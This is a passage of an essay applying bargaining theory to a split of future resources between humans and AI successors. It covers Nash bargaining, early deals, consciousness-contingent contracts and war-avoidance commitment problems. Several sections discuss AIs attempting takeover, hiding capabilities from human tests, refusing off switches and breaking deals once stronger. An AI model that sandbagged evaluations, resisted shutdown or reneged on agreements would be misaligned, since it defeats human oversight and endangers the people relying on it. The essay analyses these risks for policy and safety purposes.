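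The division could still be quite stable. Under the even-odds deal, successionists score 0.97, so they would gain from fighting only if their chance of winning rose above 97 per cent. A moderate shift in power might make them want to renegotiate, but it would not make war attractive. The humanists' position is nearly the same.

Nash's original paper considers only cases in which neither person can harm the other without consent. Here, each camp could worsen the outcome the other would get without a deal, so a side might threaten damage just to get better terms. The calculations above assume that neither side makes such threats.

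### Why it pays to exaggerate

Humanists get 3.1 per cent at even odds because they want so little. Humanists with linear values would get half in the same position. Under both rules, a bargainer does better when the opponent's values level off more sharply. In Kıbrıs's tariff example, the Nash tariff would have been one half instead of one third if the country's values had been linear.

This rewards pretending to want more. If humanists claimed to need a hundredth of all resources to be half satisfied, ten times the true figure, their share would triple to 9 per cent. If they claimed to have linear values, they would get half of all resources. Measured by their true values, their score would rise only from 0.97 to 0.998, while the successionists' score would fall from 0.97 to 0.5, no better than they would get by fighting.

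The general result, from *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining* (Kıbrıs, 2002), applies when everyone knows which outcomes each side prefers but not how strongly. Under the Nash rule, each side then does best by declaring values that level off as little as possible, whatever the other side declares. If there is a single good to divide, both sides do this and split it equally. The gains in the example came from humanists needing less, so an equal split wastes nearly all of them, even though it might look fair.

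Bargaining over several goods at once reduces the damage from exaggeration. Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, studied two people who divide a number of goods and may misstate their values. When both declare linear values and neither could gain by changing their declaration, the outcome matches a market in which each starts with half of every good and trades at fixed prices. Humanists would in effect start with half of the space near Earth and half of the distant galaxies, and could trade distant galaxies for the rest of the nearby space. Exaggeration would still affect how much they got for those galaxies, but it would not eliminate the gains from caring about different places.

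Tylermjohn has called for a "bargain solver", a technical tool that would let AI systems find the deal that gives each member of a group as much as possible of what they want. Such a tool could do the arithmetic in this section instantly. It would also need a way to find out what people want, since asking them would give them a reason to exaggerate. Choices with real consequences would be better evidence. For example, someone who claims linear values should be willing to exchange a guaranteed galaxy for a 2 per cent chance of a hundred.

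### If humanists mind what successors do

So far the humanists' score has depended only on their own share. If they also dislike what happens in the rest of the universe, the gains shrink quickly.

Suppose humanists think a universe entirely in successors' hands would be as bad as an entirely human one would be good, and that the harm grows in proportion to the successors' share. Their score becomes *x* / (*x* + 0.001) − (1 − *x*), which runs from −1 to about +1, and an even chance of winning or losing everything is worth about 0 to them. Their Nash share rises to 25 per cent. They score only 0.25, because successors still hold three-quarters of the universe, and the successionists' score falls from 0.97 to 0.75.

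If humanists think the successors' universe would be ten times as bad as a human one would be good, their share rises to about 48 per cent. Successionists score about 0.52, hardly more than they expect from fighting. The two camps' interests are then almost completely opposed, so a deal gains them little beyond avoiding the losses of a war.

An agreed ban on mass suffering could therefore be worth a lot to successionists as well. If suffering is the only thing that humanists object to in distant galaxies, and they trust the ban, the deal again gives humans 3.1 per cent and each side 0.97. A ban would do less for humanists who object to the successors existing at all.

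### Why the rule needs no common scale

An arbitrator who added the two scores would also give humanists about 3.1 per cent in the main example. But she would be treating one humanist point as equal to one successionist point, and a successionist may say that billions of galaxies full of bliss matter far more than the comfort of one species. If the arbitrator agrees and counts successionist points 1,000 times as heavily, the sum is largest when humanists get nothing, whereas giving humanist points that extra weight instead would raise their share to 99.9 per cent.

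Philosophers disagree about whether there is any correct exchange rate between moral theories. Kaczmarek and colleagues illustrate the problem with absolutist deontology, which sorts acts into permitted and forbidden, and scalar utilitarianism, which only ranks outcomes as better or worse. It is hard to see what would make breaking an absolute prohibition equal to losing some particular amount of happiness. MacAskill and others think there may still be a universal scale on which every theory's reasons have a definite strength. Critics reply that a moral system is a whole way of seeing the world, so there is no neutral standard for comparing two of them.

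The Nash solution works without an exchange rate between the two sides' scores. If successionists multiply all their scores by 1,000, the product for every possible deal also becomes 1,000 times as large, so the same deal still has the largest product. Under a rule that equalised the gains, rescaling the scores could change the deal. Kıbrıs also gives a version of the tariff example in which both sides' values are linear. Doubling the European Union's scores there does not change what the Union wants, yet an equal-gains rule would move the tariff from 0.5 to 0.67, which would leave the Union worse off.

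The Nash rule uses information about how strongly each side feels, but only by comparing that side's own preferences with one another. For example, a humanist might care as much about moving from nothing to a thousandth of the universe as about moving from a thousandth to nearly all of it. She can show this through the gambles she would accept, without claiming that either step matters more to her than a step matters to successionists. This is enough for a negotiation, but it will disappoint anyone who thinks one side has more at stake, because the rule doesn't account for that possibility or show that it is false.

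### A moral parliament

The same mathematics can guide one person who is unsure which moral view is right. Bostrom (2009) suggested imagining a parliament in which each moral theory has seats in proportion to the probability the person gives it. The delegates bargain and vote, and the person does what they decide. He offered this as a metaphor rather than an exact method. Newberry and Ord (2021) developed the idea in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. They favour proportional chances voting, in which an option with 30 per cent of the votes has a 30 per cent chance of winning. Under majority voting, the delegates for a theory with 51 per cent of the seats could ignore all the others. Under proportional chances voting, larger groups of delegates have a reason to compromise with smaller ones, because every vote adds to an option's chance of winning.

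A government torn between humanism and successionism could use such a parliament to choose a policy. Each view would get seats according to how convincing it was, regardless of its supporters' military power. The Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves makes the idea precise with the Nash bargaining solution in her slides, *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty*. A theory's probability sets its bargaining weight. If the theories fail to agree, a lottery decides, and each theory's chance of getting its favourite option equals its probability.

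Probability therefore counts twice. In the main example, if the government thought humanism 90 per cent likely, humans would get about 25 per cent of the resources and successionists would score about 0.75. If it thought humanism only 10 per cent likely, humans would get about 0.3 per cent and humanists would score about 0.75. Even the side that the government thinks is probably wrong gets most of what it wants, provided the resources can be divided. Greaves shows that when there are only two options and no compromise between them, the solution is the default lottery.

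The 3.1 per cent share depends on humanists being afraid of losing everything, so a different default can change the answer completely. Kaczmarek and colleagues give each theory a share of the resources instead of a chance of winning them all, and let the theories trade from there. With equal probabilities, humanists would start with half of everything and score 0.998. If there were nothing else to trade, they would have no reason to give any of it up, and successionists would remain at 0.5. The same would be true of two real camps if a war between them was likely to end in an equal partition instead of total victory.

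*A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) describes a basic difficulty in choosing the default, the outcome if bargaining fails, because nothing happens when theories in one person's head fail to agree. Real camps do not have this problem, though they may disagree about who would win. The 2019 version tentatively concluded that bargaining was worse than at least one form of the usual method, which weights each theory's verdict by its probability and adds up the results. The published version (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2024) calls this an open question.

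One of their objections to the Nash solution is that its result depends on which decisions a person considers together. They imagine Jenny, who is equally unsure between utilitarianism and common-sense morality. She must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give money to prevent human extinction or to help homeless people nearby. The choice about money matters most under utilitarianism, while the choice about killing matters most under common-sense morality. If Jenny applies the Nash solution to each decision separately, she tosses a coin for each, and her expected score is 0 under both theories. If she applies it to both decisions together, she lets the two die and gives the money to prevent extinction, which scores 9 out of a possible 10 under both theories.

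This is awkward for a theory of how one person should decide, because no one can consider every choice in life at once. But two negotiating camps can choose their agenda. They would do better to negotiate territory, voting rules and the treatment of digital minds together, because they could miss most of the gains if they settled each in a separate round of talks.

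## Should a deal be struck before anyone knows who will prevail?

Fin Moorhouse argues in Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) that some bargains must be made early, because they are possible only while nobody knows how things will turn out. An insurer, for example, will cover a house against lightning only before lightning strikes it. Moorhouse therefore disagrees, in these cases, with the many people who think humanity should settle nothing important about the far future until it has learned more and thought for longer, with AI's help.

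Moorhouse's main case is the United States and China, rather than humanists and successionists. He imagines the two countries just before an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly speeds up the development of better AI. Either country might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on everyone else.

### A gamble worth 100 units

Suppose each country has an even chance of winning. The winner will control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1 unit. Both value resources logarithmically, so each tenfold increase is worth the same to them. If 1 unit scores 0, then 10 units score 1, 100 units score 2 and 10,000 units score 4. The gamble therefore scores 2 on average, the same as 100 units for certain. An even split would give each country 5,000 units, fifty times as much.

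A country with a probability *p* of winning has an expected score of 4*p*, so it will accept nothing below 10^(4*p*) units.

| Leader's chance of winning | Least the leader will accept | Least the other will accept | Units left to divide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90 per cent | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 95 per cent | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,689 |
| 99 per cent | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

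Moorhouse calls the last column the surplus and measures it in resources instead of each side's own scores. The surplus shrinks because the leader's minimum rises by thousands of units, while the other country's minimum starts at only 100 and can't fall much. Both countries would accept an even split until the leader's chance of prevailing passes about 92 per cent.

Waiting reduces the amount the two sides can expect to divide, although a country that is behind might hope to get better terms if its luck turns. Suppose the leader has an 80 per cent chance of prevailing, which leaves 8,409 units to divide, and next year's news is equally likely to move that chance to 95 or 65 per cent. The amount to divide will then be 3,689 or 9,577 units, an average of 6,633. Moorhouse proves that the expected amount falls from any starting odds, provided both sides agree on the odds and update them rationally.

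The countries would lose less by waiting than that fall suggests, since a later deal would still divide all 10,000 units, but they would lose certainty about their shares. If they always shared the surplus equally, the leader would value next year's uncertain deal as much as a guaranteed 6,503 units, and the other country would value it as much as a guaranteed 2,981. Those amounts total 9,484, so by signing now they could share the remaining 516 units as gains. The leader would still refuse an equal division of the surplus today, which would give it only 5,789 units, so the other country would have to offer more.

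Eric Drexler, a researcher known for his work on nanotechnology, made a related argument in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*. If AI makes total resources a thousand times larger, a rival who has half now and keeps that share will own 1,000 times as much. Seizing 90 per cent would raise that to 1,800 times, but on a logarithmic scale this increases the gain by less than a tenth. Securing a share then matters much more than enlarging it, but only if the rivals understand this in advance.

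Sharing the prize can also make the race safer. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models rivals who release a dangerous AI too soon because they fear coming second. In the model, this incentive disappears if they agree to share the prize equally. Humanists would welcome a slower race, and so should successionists who worry that a hurried project would produce an AI that feels nothing.

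### Insurance between the two camps

A party with linear values gains nothing from this kind of insurance. It would value an even chance of 10,000 units at about 5,000, which is what an equal split would give it. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) applies the same reasoning to an AI that thinks it has an even chance of taking over the universe. If its values are linear, people would have to offer it more than half of the universe to stop it from trying. If developers had trained it to value each extra dollar less than the last, it might prefer a 51 per cent chance of $394 to a 50 per cent chance of the universe.

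But a linear party can sell insurance. In one of Moorhouse's examples, Annie has linear values and Bob has logarithmic ones. Each will own either 100 units or 10, with equal probability, depending on whether a huge new resource comes onto the market. They agree that Bob will pay Annie 30 units if they each own 100, and Annie will pay Bob 8 if they each own 10. Annie's average rises from 55 units to 66. Bob's falls from 55 to 44, but he prefers the new gamble because its worst case is 18 units instead of 10.

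Humanists and successionists could make a similar deal, because neither camp knows whether people will build advanced AI under human control. Humanists might forbid successors altogether if people keep control, and the successors might leave humans nothing if they don't. In the earlier bargaining example, satiable humanists and linear successionists have even odds of winning everything, so each has an average score of 0.5. Humanists could insure themselves against losing by promising successionists 10 per cent of the resources if humanists win, in return for 1 per cent if successionists win. The humanists' average score would then rise to 0.95, and the successionists' to 0.545.

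A fixed share for humans would be better still. Under the Nash solution, humans get 3.1 per cent whoever wins, and both camps score 0.97. The next table shows how each camp would fare on average if they started at even odds, waited to sign, and then agreed on the Nash share for the odds at signing.

| Odds when they sign | Each camp's average score |
|---|---|
| Even | 0.97 |
| 9 to 1 in favour of either side | 0.95 |
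| 99 to 1 in favour of either side | 0.85 |
| One side has already won | 0.50 |

With these values, the two camps would lose only 0.02 by waiting to learn more until the odds reached 9 to 1, so the argument for the earliest possible deal is weaker for them than for Moorhouse's two countries. Waiting is still risky because the odds might not move gradually. A secret breakthrough could take them from nearly even to nearly certain before negotiations began.

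The insurance also would not cover an AI that escaped everyone's control and cared about nothing either camp values. That would be a disaster for both camps, and neither could compensate the other.

### A contract that depends on consciousness

Some deals depend on what people later discover instead of on who prevails. Moorhouse describes Ava, who thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the best future is the one with the greatest total well-being. If it is, she believes resources can do 100 times as much good as they otherwise would. Ben values resources equally in both cases. Each will own 50 units of resources either way. Ben agrees to give Ava all 50 of his units if that view proves correct, and she agrees to give him 6 of hers if it doesn't. The deal raises Ava's expected good from 545 to about 1,040 and Ben's expected resources from 50 to 50.4.

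Moorhouse suggests that a wager could also depend on which theory of consciousness is right. This would suit successionists such as Shiller and Faggella, who would see no value in galaxies run by machines that feel nothing. They should be willing to give up resources if the successors feel nothing, in exchange for more if the successors are conscious.

Suppose both camps have linear values and would otherwise split everything equally. They agree that there is an even chance that the successors will be conscious, and sign this contract:

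| | If the AIs are conscious | If they are not |
|---|---|---|
| Without the contract | Humans 50 per cent, successors 50 per cent | Humans 50 per cent, successors 50 per cent |
| With the contract | Humans 10 per cent, successors 90 per cent | Humans 100 per cent |

Humanists now get 55 per cent on average instead of 50. Successionists get 90 per cent instead of 50 in the only case where they value the resources. This is a substantial gain for two linear parties, who could gain little or nothing from an ordinary division. The gain can't get much larger, because successionists who start with half of everything can at most double their share.

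Humanists with satiable values have less reason to sign a deal. If they are already sure of 3.1 per cent, getting everything would raise their score only from 0.97 to 0.999.

The expected gains look larger if the camps disagree about the odds. If humanists put the chance that AIs will be conscious at 20 per cent, they expect to receive 82 per cent of all resources under the contract, while successionists who put it at 80 per cent also expect to do well. They can't both be right, so part of the expected gain comes from a mistaken estimate.

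### Choosing the judge

The deal is most likely to fail when somebody has to declare whether the successors are conscious. Seth, Block and Tononi (*Three reasons why AI is not conscious and perhaps never will be*, 2026) argue from neuroscience that intelligence alone is not enough for subjective experience. Berg (*The Evidence for AI Consciousness, Today*, 2025) holds that people can no longer dismiss the possibility that the most advanced AIs are conscious. The neuroscientist Steve Fleming (*Unconscious by default?*, 2026) considers both "of course AI is not conscious" and "your AI is probably already conscious" dubious.

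*AI and Consciousness* (2026) points out that one theory may class a system as conscious while another classes it as unconscious. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) summarises the physicist Roger Penrose's view that consciousness requires quantum processes in microtubules, tiny structures inside cells. A judge who agreed with him would award humanists the universe however the AIs behaved. If the judge instead believed that consciousness is nothing more than certain kinds of behaviour, today's chatbots may already pass part of the test, according to *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026). Both camps would know this when they negotiated, so in choosing a judge they could end up arguing again about who should get the universe.

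More research may not end the disagreement. Doctors can check a new test for a disease on patients known to have it, but no one has a confirmed case of AI consciousness to check a test on. *From cacophony to hierarchy* warns that test designers may therefore copy signs of consciousness from humans uncritically, or design tests that assume the answer.

Instead of choosing one theory, the camps could use a method like the one in *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), which combines the results of many theories and gives more weight to those that experts find more plausible. A contract could specify the method in advance and set the successors' share at 90 per cent multiplied by the resulting probability. At a probability of 30 per cent, they would get 27 per cent. A small change in the weights could then not move most of the universe from one camp to the other, but the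 contract would lose much of its benefit if the probability stayed near the middle. The camps would still have to agree on which experts to consult.

Moorhouse proposes an AI as judge. The two parties would choose a developer they both trusted, agree on the question's wording and when to ask it, and test the model for fairness and rigour beforehand. The model could rule for either party or cancel the deal. It would have no personal ties to either party, and its biases might be easier to audit than a person's.

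These are advantages in most disputes, but here an AI would be deciding whether AIs inherit the universe. Its developer could train it to affirm or deny its own consciousness, and that training might also affect its verdict on other AIs. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill said that a handful of AI companies are deciding how much discretion AI decision makers will have. Humanists would have little reason to trust a model from a company whose leaders favoured a handoff, and successionists would distrust one whose developer had trained it to deny that it had feelings.

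Unlike a homeowner insured against lightning, the parties could also influence the outcome, which here is the verdict on whether the AIs are conscious. Successionists could design AIs to pass the agreed test, and humanists could outlaw the designs most likely to be conscious. Some successors might be conscious and others not, so a better contract would require a verdict on each type of AI and tie the successors' share to the types that settled space.

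If the judge reached no verdict, the camps could return to the equal split, but the camp that expected to lose would then try to prevent a verdict. Both camps have plenty of time for research, since even another century of it would put only a tiny fraction of the galaxies out of reach.

### Moral discoveries

The camps could make a similar contract that depends on which moral view is correct. For example, successors would receive more if an agreed process found that the best future contains as much well-being as possible, whoever has it. Moorhouse thinks AI might resolve old moral questions within a few years, which would make such contracts more attractive than they are today.

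He compares this with a wager between two mathematicians whose research depends on opposite answers to an unsolved problem. A computer can check a proof line by line, but nobody has a similar way to check a moral conclusion. The losing camp could reply that the judge started from the wrong assumptions, and it might be right. A humanist like Panickssery could still accept the wager for the territory she might win, but a verdict against her wouldn't weaken her attachment to her own species.

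A reader called OscarD, commenting on Moorhouse's forum summary, *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026), suggested a more ambitious deal in which the United States and China build one superintelligence together, agree on how it should reflect on morality, and let it act on its conclusions. Each country presumably believes that honest reflection would vindicate its own values, so each would expect to gain more than from a deal based on shared odds. Humanists and successionists might feel equally confident. But letting a superintelligence act on its own moral conclusions would hand control to an AI, so a strict humanist would lose her say even if it agreed with her. She could more easily accept a verdict that reallocated only a limited amount of distant territory.

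### Signing before anyone understands

*Carving up the future*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses a treaty between Spain and Portugal as a warning. Within 15 months of Columbus's return from his first voyage to the Americas in March 1493, the two countries had agreed on a line dividing the non-Christian world between them. Brazilians still speak Portuguese because of where that line fell, though the negotiators had no maps of the new lands and Columbus insisted until his death that he had reached Asia.

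Humanists and successionists would know even less about what they were dividing. Moorhouse accepts that this is the main objection to early deals. Societies stop children from signing long-term employment contracts because children may not appreciate what they are giving up, and adults making an early deal may not appreciate it any better. Someone might sell a claim to future resources because she can't imagine wanting more than she has, and later discover many things she would have done with them.

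Regret alone doesn't show that a deal was unwise. A homeowner whose house never burns down gets no payout from fire insurance, but still had good reason to buy it. A humanist who won control and then had to give up 10 per cent of the universe would be in the same position. It would be different if she learned that her values had been linear all along, because then she would have misjudged how much that 10 per cent was worth to her. Waiting would help her avoid that mistake, but if the successionists won in the meantime, she might get nothing.

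Early deals could also be unfair to the poor. According to Moorhouse, the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for an equal share of national wealth in the 1990s. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost at once for trivial sums, and a small group of insiders became extremely rich. If governments gave everyone a tradable title to some stars, rich successionists could buy up much of humanity's territory from people who needed to pay the rent. The sellers might never be able to buy it back, since AI could by then have made their labour worthless.

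Keeping the titles untradable would prevent this, but then people couldn't bargain with them. If governments negotiated for their citizens instead, poor people wouldn't have to sell alone or in a hurry, though they would depend on how well their governments represented them.

### Caps, voiding clauses and tests

One of the guardrails Moorhouse suggests is a cap on the share of future resources that anyone may stake, perhaps at 10 per cent of each person's eventual claim. This cap would still allow the insurance deal, in which humanists give up 10 per cent if they win and receive 1 per cent if they lose. It would rule out the fixed 3.1 per cent share, which requires humanists to give up nearly everything they might win. Humanists, who need little, would score 0.95 instead of 0.97, but successionists would lose most of their gains from trade, scoring 0.545 instead of 0.97.

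Another safeguard is a clause that voids a deal if one party badly misjudged it, given what people could have known at the time. Courts already release people from contracts they signed under duress or because of certain mistakes, though poor judgement alone isn't enough. Moorhouse would allow broader grounds, and the parties could name a future AI model to decide. It would be hard to tell a real misjudgement from ordinary disappointment at losing, since every loser would have a reason to plead misjudgement. If the clause were too generous, the insurance would be worthless.

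A society could also require people to show that they understand a deal before they sign it. Such a test might have protected many of the Russians who sold their vouchers. But people already disagree about how much understanding to require before someone donates an organ or chooses euthanasia, and they would find it harder to agree on a test of wisdom. It could also let the few who passed decide everybody's future.

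The two camps could also put a time limit on their deal. The countries that signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because they didn't know how valuable the continent's resources would be. A short treaty would limit the damage from a mistake, but the stronger side would demand better terms at each renewal, which is the risk the weaker side wanted to insure against. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests agreements on space resources that take effect only after a trigger, such as the space economy reaching 1 per cent of the size of Earth's. The camps could use a trigger to settle terms now without dividing anything until the question was urgent.

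Moorhouse concedes that all of these protections have gaps and that they would also block some good deals. He favours gradually allowing the most promising kinds of deal.

### Fixing only principles, or agreeing not to build

Owen Cotton-Barratt, who worked with Greaves on bargaining between moral theories, commented under Moorhouse's summary that voiding clauses might be more useful than Moorhouse realised. If people can trust wiser decision makers to cancel a bad deal later, he suggests, perhaps they can also trust them to work out nearly all of its details. The parties would agree now only on the general principles of the exchange, and later decision makers would interpret those principles fairly and benevolently. Cotton-Barratt also suspects wise deals would look quite different from any Moorhouse describes.

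Agreeing on principles instead of detailed terms would protect the camps from many mistakes about galaxies, consciousness and their own values. But the winner could interpret a principle such as "each side receives a fair share" in many ways. Successors might sincerely conclude that a fair share for humans was a comfortable reserve with no say in anything. Humanists could reduce this risk by fixing a few minimum terms, such as human survival and control of the solar system, and leaving the rest to principles. *Carving up the future* similarly recommends ruling out futures that nearly everyone already rejects, such as rule by immortal sadistic dictators or the creation of minds designed to lie about whether they are suffering.

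A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Moorhouse's summary questions whether deals have to come early. The commenter suggests that some kinds of agent might share after winning, even without having promised to, because they would have wanted that kind of insurance beforehand. The commenter still supports early deals, as long as this better arrangement replaces them if it works, and admits that some agents may not be capable of it in time. A camp that relied on the winner's generosity would have no insurance if the winner turned out to be selfish.

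Michael Dickens, another reader of Moorhouse's summary, would much prefer that the United States and China, if they were willing to cooperate on superintelligence, first agree not to build it until there was a broad consensus on how to do so safely. They could then agree on what it should do. His proposal goes further than those of the leading companies. FQxI's *Could AI Become Conscious?* reports that in September 2026 Dario Amodei called for slower improvement in AI's capabilities, and that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said much the same.

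Dickens's order suits humanists, and it also has advantages for a bargain. While nobody is building superintelligence, neither camp can gain a large lead, so the uncertainty that makes insurance possible lasts longer. Successionists with linear values would lose little from the delay itself. They would worry more that the consensus would never come, since a permanent ban would give humanists everything without their having to concede anything. Successionists would have good reason to refuse Dickens's agreement unless it also stated what evidence would end the ban and what share successors would then receive.

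## What would hold the stronger side to its promise?

AI successors would probably end up much stronger than their human trading partners, and could then break the deal. Ord considers lack of trust the main practical obstacle to moral trade. He distinguishes factual trust, which is confidence that the other party will do what it promised, from counterfactual trust, which is confidence that it wouldn't have done the same thing without a deal.

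In Ord's first example, Victoria and Paul are friends, and they check that the deal is being kept by asking each other about it once a year. Strangers could show receipts for their donations, or put money in escrow with a third party and forfeit it if they cheat. Regular checks also help, because a cheat who gets caught loses the benefits of every later year. But escrow doesn't deter a party that can overpower the escrow holder, and losing later benefits doesn't deter one that needs to cheat only once.

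Counterfactual trust is harder to establish. Paul may not know whether he would have given up meat anyway, and no contract can settle it. Ord thinks the problem is smallest in short deals between people who know each other's character, but this deal would cover billions of years. Humanists might demand concessions in return for galaxies they never intended to use. Successionists might demand them in return for a human reserve they would have granted anyway, as Shiller would grant a few small human communities. Either would only make the trade unfair. Factual trust matters far more here, because humans could lose everything if successors broke a promise to leave them alone.

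### Why rational parties fight

War destroys things that both sides want, so there should always be some division that both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon considered three reasons why rational governments might fail to agree on such a division.

One obstacle to a deal is private information. Before the war of 1904, Russia underrated Japan's army. Japan could not correct the mistake, because the Russians had no reason to believe boasts and revealing Japan's war plans would have made winning harder. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein expects this problem to be worse between humans and AIs. People can't work out an AI's chance of victory from its test scores, they have no past wars with AIs to learn from, and those who think of AI as a docile tool may assume they can't lose.

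AIs may also have a reason to hide their strength. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, models humans who would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable. If highly capable AIs lose little by hiding their strength and are not too common, they all pretend to be weaker, including the well-meaning ones. Humans then learn nothing from their tests, and they can't treat concealment as a sign of bad intentions.

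Another possibility is that nobody can divide the prize, as when only one prince can sit on the throne of Spain. Fearon finds this less convincing, because rivals can usually add side payments or take turns, and *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* points out that they can draw lots. Powell (2006) argues that indivisible prizes are a case of Fearon's remaining answer, the commitment problem. A lottery could settle who gets the throne only if the loser accepted the result.

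In a commitment problem, a deal fails because both sides know that one of them will later be able to gain by breaking it. This can happen even if nobody is greedy, ill-informed or mistaken.

### A deal that both sides want and cannot make

Suppose humans and AIs are dividing resources worth 100 points in each of the next two decades. Humans would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war today, but only a 10 per cent chance in the second decade, when the AIs will be stronger. A war takes 10 points from each side, and the winner keeps everything from then on.

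| What happens | Humans' total | AIs' total |
|---|---|---|
| War now | 110 | 70 |
| Humans get 60 and AIs get 40 in each decade | 120 | 80 |
| Humans get everything now, AIs get everything later | 100 | 100 |

Both sides prefer the 60–40 split to war. But in the second decade humans would gain nothing on average from a war, because a 10 per cent chance of 100 points only covers the cost of fighting. They would then accept almost any terms, and the AIs would have no reason to keep offering 60. The AIs can credibly offer at most the 100 points available in the first decade. Humans expect 110 from attacking immediately, so they attack.

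The humans in this example would attack now because they fear the peace they would have to accept later, not because they fear a later attack by the AIs. Fearon stresses that this is why a declining power fights. The deal could still hold if power shifted less or war did more damage. If the humans' chance of winning fell only to 25 per cent, they could count on 15 points in the second decade, and the AIs could bring the humans' total above 110. If war took 25 points from the humans instead of 10, attacking now would be worth only 95.

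Fearon also gives a version with an endless series of periods. Let *p*₁ be the rising side's chance of winning now and *p*₂ its chance from the next period onward. Let *c* be the declining side's cost of war, and *δ* the value of next period's resources as a fraction of this period's. The declining side attacks if

*δp*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − *δ*)².

When both sides are very patient, *δ* is close to 1 and the right-hand side is close to zero, so nearly any expected shift in power is enough to cause war. Patient successionists lose little by waiting and negotiating, but patience makes this problem worse.

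Humanists with satiable values are easier to reassure. In the earlier example with even odds, they score 0.97 if the successors honour the deal and can expect 0.5 from fighting. Even if betrayal would leave them with nothing, they should sign as long as they put the chance of betrayal below about 48 per cent. The successors would gain only the last 3.1 per cent of the resources by cheating. If someone could impose a penalty slightly larger than that, it would deter them.

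### When the deal itself shifts power

Two sides may be bargaining over something that would make whoever gets it stronger. In 1939 Stalin demanded some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they thought he would use the islands to press them for more, and this led to a war that both sides would have preferred to avoid. Goldstein finds the same difficulty in two likely disputes with AIs. An AI would become weaker by accepting an off switch, and it would become stronger if people let it improve itself.

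Mercury would be another case, since successors who owned it could build the most powerful machine in the solar system. But Fearon notes that strategic territory leads to war only if the sides can't trade it in small enough pieces. Humanists could license a hundredth of the planned solar collectors, see how the successors behaved, and then license more. Goldstein cites later work by Fearon suggesting that rational parties can often bargain through a gradual shift in power. Sudden jumps are more dangerous, and AI abilities sometimes appear abruptly as developers train larger models, so Goldstein recommends capping increases in AI capabilities.

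A rising power can also give away some of its new strength. In classical European diplomacy, states that gained territory were expected to allow their rivals compensating gains, which made a preventive attack less tempting. Successors could likewise leave the launch site or the chip factories under human control. This works only while those facilities are important to the successors and they can't quickly build replacements.

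### The signers and the ones who must comply

In Fearon's model, the side that makes the promise also has to keep it later. In this trade, human successionists would make the promise, but the AIs they hope for would have to keep it. Many of those AIs don't exist yet, so even a sincere successionist could promise something she can't deliver.

Companies could face a smaller version of this problem. Suppose two AI developers agree to share their profits, and one builds an AI whose only aim is to enrich that company's shareholders. The AI could earn money through a secret subsidiary and send it straight to the shareholders, leaving the partner with no claim on it. To prevent this, the companies could agree to build only AIs that obey the law and treat the agreement as binding on the AIs themselves. A neutral inspector, sworn to secrecy, could examine the AIs during training. The companies could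 also agree that neither would use an AI lawyer in a dispute unless the other had the same one.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how a country with much more powerful AI could reassure others that it would respect their sovereignty. One option is to write that commitment into its model specifications, the documents that set out how AI systems should behave. But current training methods, such as rewarding answers that people rate highly, sometimes fail to produce the specified behaviour. Better methods matter most in high-stakes situations, where an AI may be under pressure to get around its instructions. The country would also have to prove to outsiders that the methods had worked, and this problem could remain even after progress on alignment.

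Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* suggests that AIs might make their commitments verifiable with interpretability tools, which examine what happens inside a model. They could also hand later decisions to successors trained to follow a particular decision theory, or put norms of impartial bargaining into a specification that outsiders can audit. Such inspection would be more convincing than a record of good behaviour, because an AI keeping its word while humans can still switch it off is weak evidence of what it will do when they can't.

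Humanists should be especially wary of a successor with purely utilitarian values. Ord points out that if nobody can enforce a deal and breaking it won't damage anyone's reputation, most forms of consequentialism imply that keeping it would be wrong whenever breaking it does more good. A utilitarian successor that accepted Häggström's objection to preserving the Milky Way for humans would take the galaxy back. People who think breaking promises is forbidden even when it would do more good make better trading partners. A utilitarian successionist who needs the humanists' agreement therefore has a utilitarian reason to build a successor that isn't strictly utilitarian. Keeping the promise would mean giving up about a billionth of the reachable starlight, but without the agreement the successor might never get the rest.

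Would such a successor still be worthy? A permanent off switch would be the kind of button that Sutton objects to, but most people consider a disposition to keep promises part of good character. The successor never made this promise, however, so it would be like a citizen whose country signed a treaty before she was born. She can reasonably regard herself as bound by the treaty, though she may also ask to renegotiate it.

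A being as wise as the successor Faggella hopes for might conclude that the old promise no longer mattered. To prevent this, its designers would have to fix some of its values in advance. However, a duty to leave one star system or galaxy alone would restrict it much less than a duty to obey humans, and most successionists could probably accept that. Those who want successors to be free to revise everything cannot offer humanists a credible promise.

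### Would powerful AIs trade with humans at all?

Katja Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, argues that people don't hire ants because they have no way to tell them what to do or what they would get for it. She is replying to a common argument that no bargain between humans and AIs could work because humans don't trade with ants. She says ants could do useful work, such as cleaning pipes, sealing small cracks and chasing away other insects, and estimates that a colony of a million could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for about $5 a day in food. If ants understood even one offer, to leave the house in exchange for a plate of honey in the garden, both species would gain. Communication is the most important difference between the two cases, because AIs will be able to talk to humans.

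Critics answer that communication isn't enough. People communicate fairly well with dogs, but they own dogs instead of trading with them, and they bred wolves into animals that would do what their owners wanted. People also drove the Syrian wild ass to extinction after they found a better animal to ride. Grace accepts that AIs will eventually be able to do everything humans can, whereas ants can still do things that people can't. Her argument makes a period of trade more likely but doesn't show that the trade would last.

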